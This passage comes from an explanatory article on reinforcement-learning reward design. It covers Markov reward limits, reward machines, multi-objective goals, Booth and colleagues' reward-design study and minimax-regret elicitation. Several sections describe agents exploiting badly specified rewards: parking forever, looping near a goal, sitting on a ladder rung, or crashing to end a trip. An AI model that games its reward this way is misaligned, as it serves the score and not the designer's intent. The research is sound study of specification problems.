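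Giving the robot a reward of 1 for each half it takes to the left room keeps the halves together as long as the robot controls both choices, because it will always go left. But if the left room is locked on the first trip, the robot takes the first half to the right room and, once somebody has unlocked the door, takes the second half to the left one. The best policy under this reward is one the designer wants, but the reward wrongly ranks splitting the halves above taking both to the right room.

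The designer can remove the contradiction by storing the first choice in the state. State $y$ becomes two states, $y_L$ and $y_R$. Going left earns 1 in $y_L$ and 0 in $y_R$, and going right earns 0 in $y_L$ and 1 in $y_R$. All four outcomes now have the correct score.

A larger problem is that storing past choices multiplies the number of states. One stored two-way choice creates two versions of each state that follows it. If the reward depended in some arbitrary way on ten earlier two-way choices, the state would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions, and the designer would have to set a reward in each one. The agent would also visit each version less often and so learn more slowly. Pitis describes a general construction that groups all histories after which the agent's preferences are the same. The number of groups may be infinite even if the original environment has finitely many states.

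### Reward machines

Often a task needs very little memory. A reward machine is a small device with a few internal states that runs alongside the environment. When certain events happen, it changes its internal state and outputs a reward. For the bookcase, it could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | First half arrives on the left | 0 | First half on the left |
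| Nothing delivered | First half arrives on the right | 0 | First half on the right |
| First half on the left | Second half arrives on the left | 1 | Finished |
| First half on the left | Second half arrives on the right | 0 | Finished |
| First half on the right | Second half arrives on the right | 1 | Finished |
| First half on the right | Second half arrives on the left | 0 | Finished |

The agent observes the machine's state as well as the environment's, so the reward again depends only on the current combined state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this lets standard learning algorithms, which couldn't otherwise handle a history-dependent reward, work as usual. If the bookcase came in ten pieces, the machine would need only one more state, for when a piece has gone to the wrong room.

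Reward machines work well for tasks with a fixed order. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) is an office environment where the agent has to complete three sub-tasks in order, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10. A reward machine only has to track how many sub-tasks the agent has finished.

Ordinary reward machines output fixed numbers, so they can't represent a reward that varies at random, for example because of a noisy sensor. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* generalises them to handle this. Counting also makes reward machines large. If the owner wanted two rooms to receive equal numbers of parcels over twenty deliveries, the machine would have to track a difference anywhere from −20 to 20, or 41 values. Someone also still has to choose the rewards, such as 10 for the third sub-task and 2 for the second.

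### Finding a reward for a given task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set should be optimal, and every other policy should be worse.
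- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some bad.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** An example is reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

Their main theorem is that for each of the three kinds of task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express in a given environment. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. In another, which closely resembles the bookcase example, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. For both to be optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, which makes all four possible policies optimal, including the two unacceptable ones.

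*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) presents the result as a limit on which goals Markov rewards can express. It overstates the result by saying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. An environment with one available action has only one policy, so it has no such set.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

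1. It lists the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable or fringe policy $\pi$, it calculates $\rho_\pi(s)$, the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then $\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, r(s)$, which is linear in the unknown rewards.
3. It requires all acceptable policies to have equal value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
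4. It uses linear programming, a fast standard method for problems of this form, to find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible.

If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, those rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. When rewards can be any real numbers, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If rewards must come from a finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists.

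Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want, so we can't infer from these results how often a real designer would run into the problem.

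The algorithm is of limited use to a designer because Alice has to specify which policies are acceptable before it can start. Even Regan and Boutilier's toy problem, with 90 states and 10 actions, has $10^{90}$ deterministic policies to choose from. Alice also needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

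### Limits and priorities

Many people would describe the robot's job with a limit, such as "be as fast as possible, but bump into someone on at most 1% of trips". This is a constrained MDP, which the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári describes in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) as an MDP with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict what policies may do. He thinks most problems are easiest to specify with more than one objective.

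With the two corridors from before (three minutes saved at a 1.5% risk), the fastest way to stay within the limit is to take the short one on two thirds of trips, chosen at random, which gives a bump rate of 1% and saves two minutes on average. If the designer replaces the limit with a cost $c$ per bump, a robot that takes the short corridor on a fraction $q$ of trips scores, relative to always taking the long one,

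$$q\,(3 - 0.015\,c)$$

If $c$ is below 200, the best choice is $q = 1$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 200, the best choice is $q = 0$, which leaves the allowance unused. At exactly 200, every $q$ is equally good, including those that break the limit, so no cost makes $q = 2/3$ the only best choice.

Bowling and colleagues trace such failures to violations of the independence and continuity axioms. The owner's preferences violate independence. The owner prefers always taking the long corridor to always taking the short one, because the short one breaks the limit. But when each option is mixed half and half with the long corridor, the owner prefers the mixture that includes the short corridor, because it is faster and its bump rate of 0.75% is within the limit.

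Some limits come from a regulator or an insurance contract, and the robot has to respect them whether or not they satisfy the axioms. A limit the owner chose, though, may never have been a sensible preference. If 1% is fine, it is odd for 1.01% to be unacceptable, and an owner who thinks about it may admit that the limit was a rough substitute for a penalty on bumps.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that no fixed reward function over states and actions can express a broad class of goals that includes constrained MDPs. They instead treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. For the robot, the penalty for a bump would rise when the bump rate was above 1% and fall when it was below.

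An owner might instead say "safety first, speed second". Taken literally, this is a lexicographic preference, in which any reduction in the chance of a bump outweighs any saving of time. Such a preference violates continuity. Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers, compared by their first entries, then by later entries to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on his theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and give a condition under which the reward needs two numbers instead of one. They also find that optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have in ordinary MDPs, unlike optimal policies in constrained MDPs.

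### Goals that a weighted sum can't balance

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result about goals with several reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_k$. They ask when a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. If any reward does this, then a weighted sum does:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

They compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Except in degenerate cases, their result rules out lexicographic priorities, constraints, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising the worst of several scores.

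Take a robot that serves two hospital wards and has three possible daily schedules:

| Schedule | On-time deliveries, ward 1 | On-time deliveries, ward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

A manager who wants neither ward to have a bad day would choose C. With weights $w$ and $1-w$ on the two wards' deliveries, schedules A, B and C score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. At least one of A and B always scores 5 or more, so no weights select C. Alternating between A and B would average five deliveries per ward, but every day one ward would get nothing. The manager could get C from a single reward based on the worse-off ward's deliveries at the end of each day, but the state would then have to include both wards' deliveries so far.

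### Risk and keeping options open

Expected utility theory represents risk aversion by giving each additional unit of reward less weight. Skalse and Abate compare a certain 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would prefer the certain 5. If utility is the square root of the total, the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for $\gamma \ge 0.5$, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, one return must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A designer therefore cannot write a second reward function whose return is the square root of the first one's.

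The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including those that can't occur in a given environment. In some environments a suitable second reward exists, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to write it, and it would not work elsewhere.

Bowling and colleagues use an example to show why aversion to risk creates the problem. An agent receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses a second number, 0 or 1, to add to it. Its score is its average total minus $\lambda$ times the variance of that total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal chance, so it scores $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$. If it always chooses the opposite of the first number, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The second policy is better for any $\lambda$ above 2, but it requires the agent to remember the first number, just as the robot had to remember the first room. As with the robot,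 adding this information to the state solves the problem.

Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In one known building, the designer can list the rooms that the robot can't get out of and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task can be written as an ordinary reward in any single environment, but that no ordinary reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment.

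An earlier version of Skalse and Abate's argument was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Whether the hypothesis is false depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If it only has to make one chosen policy optimal, they note, a reward exists for any policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They defend the stricter standard because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. This is a good reason to care about more than the optimal policy, but it is less clear that the designer needs the correct order for all policies, including terrible ones that no algorithm would settle on.

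### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went beyond the reward hypothesis and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. They imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to understand tides, use tools, persuade people and run a company. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but said that a single number can represent weighted combinations of them and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases.

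Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They point out that a weighted sum can't select some of the best trade-offs, such as schedule C. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while one that has seen only the total has to learn again. Skalse and Abate's theorem also supports their view on risk, at least for a fixed reward on an unchanged state.

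Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology is weaker. Animals have separate drives for food, water and much else, and they value food more when they are hungry, which Vamplew and colleagues conclude no single objective can account for. But a single reward function can take hunger as part of the state, as the reward for Booth and colleagues' grid task does, so the changing relative value of food rules out only a fixed set of weights.

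Vamplew and colleagues also object on grounds of safety. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that with separate rewards for each objective, people can see, review and change the trade-offs the agent makes. This helps, but an agent that weighs safety separately can still weigh it too lightly or measure it badly.

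*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax, but keeps learning from a reward signal as an important special case. Designers who work within that case can still handle the bookcase, the deadline and Bowling and colleagues' risk example by adding memory to the state. They can't express the 1% limit on bumps this way, because the corridor's score stays proportional to $q$ however much of the trip the state records.

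## Why does scoring each state by how good it looks produce wrong behaviour?

Even when a good reward function exists for a task, a designer can write a bad one by not considering how the agent will use the scores. This can happen when the designer scores each state by how good it seems, which is a natural approach. The agent adds the scores up over time, so a mediocre state that it can stay in for ever may earn more than an excellent state that it can reach only through bad ones.

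### A robot that never leaves the loading bay

Suppose the delivery robot works in rounds. On each round it drives for 6 steps, getting in people's way, and then spends 10 steps handing out parcels. It can also stay parked at the loading bay. The building manager thinks that handing out parcels is the best of the three states, driving is the worst, and being parked is somewhere in between, and so scores them +1, −1 and 0.3. The average reward per step on a round is

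$$\frac{6 \times (-1) + 10 \times 1}{16} = 0.25$$

The robot earns 0.3 for each step it stays parked. Over 160 steps, parking earns 48 and ten rounds earn 40, so the best policy is never to move. If the manager changes the 0.3 to 0, the robot sets off, even though the ranking of the three states is the same in both versions.

The manager probably didn't realise what 0.3 meant. On a scale from −1 to +1,

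$$0.65 \times 1 + 0.35 \times (-1) = 0.3$$

so the score implies that a parked robot is as good as one that spends 65% of its time handing out parcels and 35% driving. A round offers only 62.5% and 37.5%, which is slightly worse. A manager who was asked to compare a parked robot with a working one in this way would hardly have chosen the parked one.

Whether 0.3 is too high also depends on how far the robot has to drive. If the drive took 3 steps instead of 6, a round would average 7/13 = 0.54 per step, and the same three scores would work well. The discount factor matters too, because the robot has to drive before it can hand anything out. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot sets off only if parking scores less than about 0.21. At $\gamma = 0.9$, parking has to score less than about −0.15, so even a score of 0 would leave the robot at the loading bay.

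### Paying for a means as if it were an end

The manager who enters the value of the empty corridor's entrance as its reward makes a related mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this mistake mathematically and call it conflation. Apart from rescaling and shifting, the reward that the designer writes is

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

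where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$ the designer has simply written down values.

The paper's example has three states, which fit the delivery robot. The robot waits for an order, which arrives with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then carries the parcel through the corridor, receiving a reward of $-1$ at each step and $M$ for delivering the parcel. After that it goes back to waiting. The robot can also stay where it is in the corridor.

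With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $M = 20$, a full cycle takes 52 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. Standing in the corridor with the parcel earns −1 per step, and no policy can do worse. But the corridor has a high value, about 18 above that of waiting, because a delivery is one step away. If the designer mixes just one part value with nine parts true reward, the scores change like this:

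| State | True reward | Reward with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an order | 0 | 0 |
| In the corridor with a parcel | −1 | 0.93 |
| Delivering | 20 | 19.96 |

Under the new scores, delivering parcels earns about 0.40 per step and standing in the corridor earns 0.93, so the robot picks up its first parcel and never delivers it. Any $\beta$ above about 0.07 has this effect here. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the conflation, the best policy for the written reward becomes the worst for the true reward when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to the high-reward state and can easily stay in one that merely leads to it.

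This pattern appeared in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. The reward function, learned from human judgements, rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely.

A hand-written reward can produce the same kind of loop. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid as quickly as possible. If the designer gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, the agent can step away from the goal without penalty, get +1 for stepping back, and repeat this forever. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal works, because the total reward is then the negative of the travel time.

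Giving a reward of 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move is better than giving +1 and 0, because stepping back and forth now lowers the total. Knox still counts it as a mistake. The total reflects the number of wrong moves instead of the time taken, and the designer has to know in advance which moves are wrong. If somebody moves the goal, the reward still directs the agent to the old location.

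Scoring actions can also be safer in general than scoring states. If each action's reward equals its advantage, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The same work found that agents did poorly when the scores only approximated the advantage, so estimating by eye how good each action is may not be much safer than scoring states.

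Loops also appear when a person watches an agent and rewards it as it acts. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed that people are biased towards giving positive reward. When the agent discounts the future only slightly, this bias leads to what they call "positive circuits", loops that can earn the agent more reward than reaching the goal.

### Trips that can end early

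Negative scores create a different problem. Suppose a designer who wants prompt deliveries subtracts 1 point per step and 10 for a crash, and a crash also ends the trip. With 50 steps left, the robot loses 50 points by finishing the trip but only 10 by crashing immediately, so crashing gives it the better score. With 8 steps left, it loses only 8 points by finishing, so it finishes, and a designer who tested it only on short trips would miss the problem.

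A crash saves the robot the cost of every later step, so crashing can have a lower total cost than finishing the trip. This can happen even though the scores look sensible individually, with a crash ten times as bad as a step of driving. One remedy is to make the crash penalty larger than the cost of the longest possible trip. Another is to keep adding the cost of the remaining steps after a crash. With 50 steps left, crashing then costs 60 and finishing costs 50, and finishing has the lower cost however small the penalty is.

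The second remedy works because it makes all trips from a given point equally long. Knox's general rule is that adding a constant to every reward is harmless if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks that run forever or for a fixed number of steps meet this condition. Tasks that end at a goal or a failure usually don't, so the designer also has to decide whether an average step should score above or below zero. In another of Knox's examples, a car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for crashing, for a total of +3, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

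### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 experts design reward functions.

The task was the grid with food and water, known as Hungry Thirsty. Walls block some of the moves, and the agent is hungry at any step unless it ate on the step before, so it has to keep eating. The reward consists of four numbers, always in this order:

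$$[\,\text{hungry and thirsty},\;\; \text{hungry only},\;\; \text{thirsty only},\;\; \text{neither}\,]$$

A participant could have copied the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, into the reward as [0, 0, 1, 1]. All of the available algorithms could learn from this reward.

The participants came from four research universities in the United States. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 worked with a 6 × 6 grid, but Booth and colleagues saw them struggling, so they gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

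Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward described the task correctly. They used value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy directly from the model, so bad luck in training couldn't make a good reward look bad. A reward was valid for a layout if the resulting policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. The number of valid submissions depended heavily on where the food and water were:

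| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

More than half of the experts submitted a reward that was wrong for the hardest layouts of a small grid, although they could have entered a correct one in a few seconds. Some may never have seen a hard layout, because the program placed the food and water at random each time they trained a new agent, but their task was to write a reward that worked in every layout. The calculation also used each participant's own discount factor, which may partly explain why some submissions failed.

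### Why the agent keeps drinking

Booth and colleagues coded the participants' remarks and found that 83% had weighed how good individual states were. Participant P25 thought being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and scored it 1, and thought being both was worst and scored it −1. P25 also considered having drunk better than having eaten, so being only hungry scored 0.3 and being only thirsty scored −0.35. The optimal policy for this reward function is to stay at the water and drink for ever.

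P25's scores for the two middle states confuse reward with value. By the metric, an agent that is only thirsty is doing well at that moment and an agent that is only hungry isn't, but P25 scored the hungry agent higher. That ranking is reasonable as a judgement of value, because an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat, while a thirsty one has to fetch water first. But when the score is used as a reward, it gives the agent 0.3 per step for being ready to eat, even if it never eats.

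A rough calculation shows why the agent stays. With a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty at each step, the agent may have to turn back to the water before it has even reached the food. Ignoring discounting and the step spent on drinking, an average round trip on the 4 × 4 grid looks like this:

| Part of the trip | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Walking towards the food (hungry only) | 2.7 steps | 6.1 steps |
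| Eating (neither) | 7.3 steps | 3.9 steps |
| Walking back (hungry and thirsty) | 2.7 steps | 6.1 steps |

At the longer distance, P25's reward gives $6.1 \times 0.3 + 3.9 \times 1 - 6.1 \times 1 \approx -0.4$ for the whole trip, or slightly below zero per step. Staying at the water and drinking earns about 0.2 to 0.3 per step. P25's agent therefore earns more by staying than by making the trip, like the robot whose reward for parking is too high.

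Whether the reward submitted by participant P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], produces the right behaviour depends on the layout. At the shorter distance, a trip averages about 0.67 per step, more than the 0.5 that the agent can earn at the water. At the longer distance, it averages only about 0.41. Consistent with these averages, Booth and colleagues found that the reward was valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but that the agent stayed hungry and not thirsty when they were in opposite corners.

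Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent visits each state. One of them, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. Yet P23's reward function gives 0.5 for that state. A designer who notices this problem still has to work out how low the reward must be.

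Booth and colleagues conclude that participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they didn't consider how rewards accumulate. Their examples support this, but they inferred it from what people said and didn't test it, for instance by teaching some participants to add up the rewards first. Scoring states by how good they look doesn't always fail. About 25 participants did it and 16 submissions were invalid in the hardest layouts, so at least nine of those participants submitted a reward that worked there.

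Booth and colleagues connect their result with Knox and Stone's earlier finding, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that non-experts also think about immediate rewards when they train an agent. Knox, who worked on both studies, wonders in his slides whether the word "reward" is part of the problem. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people give for good behaviour, so it seems natural to reward the agent in every state that looks good.

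### Rewards that suit one algorithm

The participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 97% used some form of shaping even though the task didn't need it. Some kinds of shaping leave the best policy unchanged, but shaping with freely chosen numbers, as here, isn't guaranteed to. About half of the participants named a specific error before at least one of their changes. Others guessed, such as P28, who decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to one of the states.

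A designer who keeps whichever reward gives the best training run may end up with one that works only with the algorithm and settings used in that run. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They define a reward as overfit if another reward does worse in the setting the designer tested but better across a wider range of settings.

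To see how much the setting matters, they built 5,196 reward functions for the 6 × 6 grid by choosing the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out some that plainly favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward function in each setting and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

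| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Knowing which rewards worked well in one setting is almost no help in predicting which will work well in another. Booth and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1]. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agents stayed fed for a total of about 87,000 to 102,000 steps over 2,000 episodes, compared with about 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

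Some of the disagreement between rankings has causes other than overfitting. Averages of ten runs are noisy, so even two batches with identical settings wouldn't produce the same ranking. Changing the discount factor also changes what the agent is trying to maximise. At 0.5, the agent has little reason to walk nine steps across the grid for food. The learning-rate result is better evidence of overfitting, because the learning rate affects how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

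Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks (DDQN, PPO and A2C). Because these take much longer to train, they used only 107 reward functions, all of which participants had tried and which were valid in easy layouts. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] kept DDQN agents fed for an average of 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes, but A2C agents for only 107 steps. When Booth and colleagues ran this pair 30 more times, the gap was smaller but still large. DDQN agents were fed for between 95,000 and 183,000 steps, and A2C agents for fewer than 59,000. Some shrinkage is to be expected because they had picked the most extreme difference.

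Rewards close to the task metric did well in several of these comparisons. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. The best reward for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the metric rescaled and shifted. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, the shift doesn't affect which policy is best.

Twenty-two participants tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. By Booth and colleagues' measure, 15 of them (68%) had overfit. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of about 28 steps per 200-step episode. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept them fed for 1,031 steps, or about one step in every five episodes.

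The figure of 68% probably overstates how many participants overfit. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if any reward they had tried and rejected beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps, or four steps per episode, on any one of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Participants who tried more rewards therefore had more chances to be counted. The measure also ignores which algorithm the participant used, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited that algorithm particularly well from a bad choice. It does show that experts often discarded a reward that would have served other people better.

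If researchers tune a reward with one algorithm and then use it to compare that algorithm with another, the comparison favours the first. Booth and colleagues suggest defining one reward to state the problem and another as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

### Later studies

All but one of the 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates, and they worked for an hour on a single small grid with a known metric. Experienced engineers with more time might do better, but most real tasks have more than four numbers to set and no metric to copy.

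*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a replication. In it, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the 4 × 4 grid. These reward functions came from Booth and colleagues' data or were made by rescaling and shifting rewards from it. When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the reward function that led to better policies 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than guessing. One said it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

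Participants chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw a score for each reward function, and 95% when a chart was added. The score measures how well the ranking of 12 sample trajectories by total reward agrees with an expert's ranking, so designers don't have to add up the rewards themselves. These percentages don't measure how often practitioners go wrong in general, because Muslimani and colleagues deliberately chose reward functions that rated states by how good they looked.

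In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The practitioners tried to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five of them saw the total reward of both clips in each pair, updated whenever they changed a weight. The other six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for agents trained on the second group's.

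With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The first group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect reward and four complete failures would give. But this group saw the totals throughout and still did badly, so forgetting that rewards add up can't be the whole explanation. Someone who knows the totals still has to find eight weights that put many pairs of clips in the right order, and correcting one pair may reverse another. Participants in the first group adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and those who had the score adjusted theirs 44 times.

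## How long does it take to elicit a reward function?

A designer who gives every state-action pair its own reward has far more numbers to set than the eight weights in Lunar Lander. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe the delivery robot's situation, such as whether it has a parcel, whether a person is in its way and whether the lift is working. The number of states is then

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

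With 5 actions in each state, the reward function has 5,242,880 entries. At 10 seconds per entry, filling them in would take about 607 days without stopping, or about seven years of 40-hour weeks without holidays.

This is only an illustration, since nobody would fill in such a table by hand and some combinations of facts may be impossible. But each extra fact doubles the number of entries, so typing faster hardly helps. Designers usually avoid the problem by calculating the reward from a few features. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method instead saves time by asking only about rewards that could change the choice of policy.

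### Asking only what could change the policy

For the delivery robot, knowing that a bump costs between 100 and 400 minutes was enough to settle two of the three shortcuts. Regan and Boutilier apply the same idea to a whole MDP whose transition probabilities are known:

1. The user gives a lower and an upper bound for each reward $r(s, a)$. The bounds can be wide.
2. The program finds the policy whose largest possible loss, given those bounds, is smallest.
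3. If that loss is small enough for the user, the program stops and returns the policy.
4. Otherwise, it picks a state-action pair and asks whether its reward is at least $b$, a value halfway between the two bounds.
5. The answer replaces one of the bounds, and the program returns to step 2.

The question in step 4 is a bound query, which an analyst can also put to the user as a standard gamble. The loss in step 2 is called regret. If $R$ is the set of reward functions that fit the bounds, and $V_r^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, the smallest worst-case loss is

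$$\text{MMR}(R) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \in R}\; \Big( \max_{\pi'} V_r^{\pi'} - V_r^{\pi} \Big)$$

The expression in brackets is how much worse $\pi$ does than the best policy for $r$. The middle maximum gives the reward function for which this loss is greatest, and the minimum gives the policy for which that greatest loss is smallest. MMR stands for minimax regret.

The short corridor saves three minutes per trip at a 1.5% risk of a bump. If a bump is as bad as 400 minutes of delay, a robot that always uses the short corridor loses 0.015 × 400 − 3 = 3 minutes per trip compared with the best policy. If a bump is as bad as 100 minutes, a robot that always uses the long corridor loses 3 − 0.015 × 100 = 1.5 minutes. A robot that chooses at random, using the short corridor on a third of its trips, loses 1 minute per trip on average at either extreme, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case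 loss.

The halfway point between 100 and 400 is 250, so the program asks whether a bump is worse than 250 minutes of delay. If the owner says yes, the long corridor is best for every remaining cost, and the program stops. If the true cost is 180, the owner says no, and the questions continue:

| What the program knows about the cost of a bump | Share of trips through the short corridor | Largest possible loss per trip |
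|---|---|---|
| Between 100 and 400 | 1/3 | 1 minute |
| Between 100 and 250 | 2/3 | 0.5 minutes |
| Between 175 and 250 | 1/3 | 0.25 minutes |

After two questions, it's still unclear which corridor is better, but the difference is known to be small. An owner who doesn't mind losing 15 seconds can stop here.

A designer could instead choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable rewards, a rule known as maximin. With a range of 100 to 400, this means planning for a cost of 400 and always using the long corridor, which loses 1.5 minutes per trip if the true cost is 100. Regan and Boutilier argue that this makes maximin policies too cautious, and they also found maximin less useful for choosing questions.

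With thousands of unknown rewards, the program has to decide which one to ask about. It scores each pair by

$$f(s, a) \times \big( r_{\max}(s, a) - r_{\min}(s, a) \big)$$

where $f(s, a)$ is how often the current policy is expected to visit the pair, with later visits discounted, and the brackets contain the gap between the bounds. The program asks about the pair with the highest score. A pair that the robot visits twice per trip and whose reward is uncertain by 5 points scores 10. A pair that it visits once in a thousand trips and whose reward is uncertain by 300 points scores only 0.3, so the program leaves it for later and may never ask about it.

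### How many questions it took

With 50 unknown rewards, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. In the problem with two computer servers and 900 state-action pairs, the largest possible regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned about 12% of the pairs.

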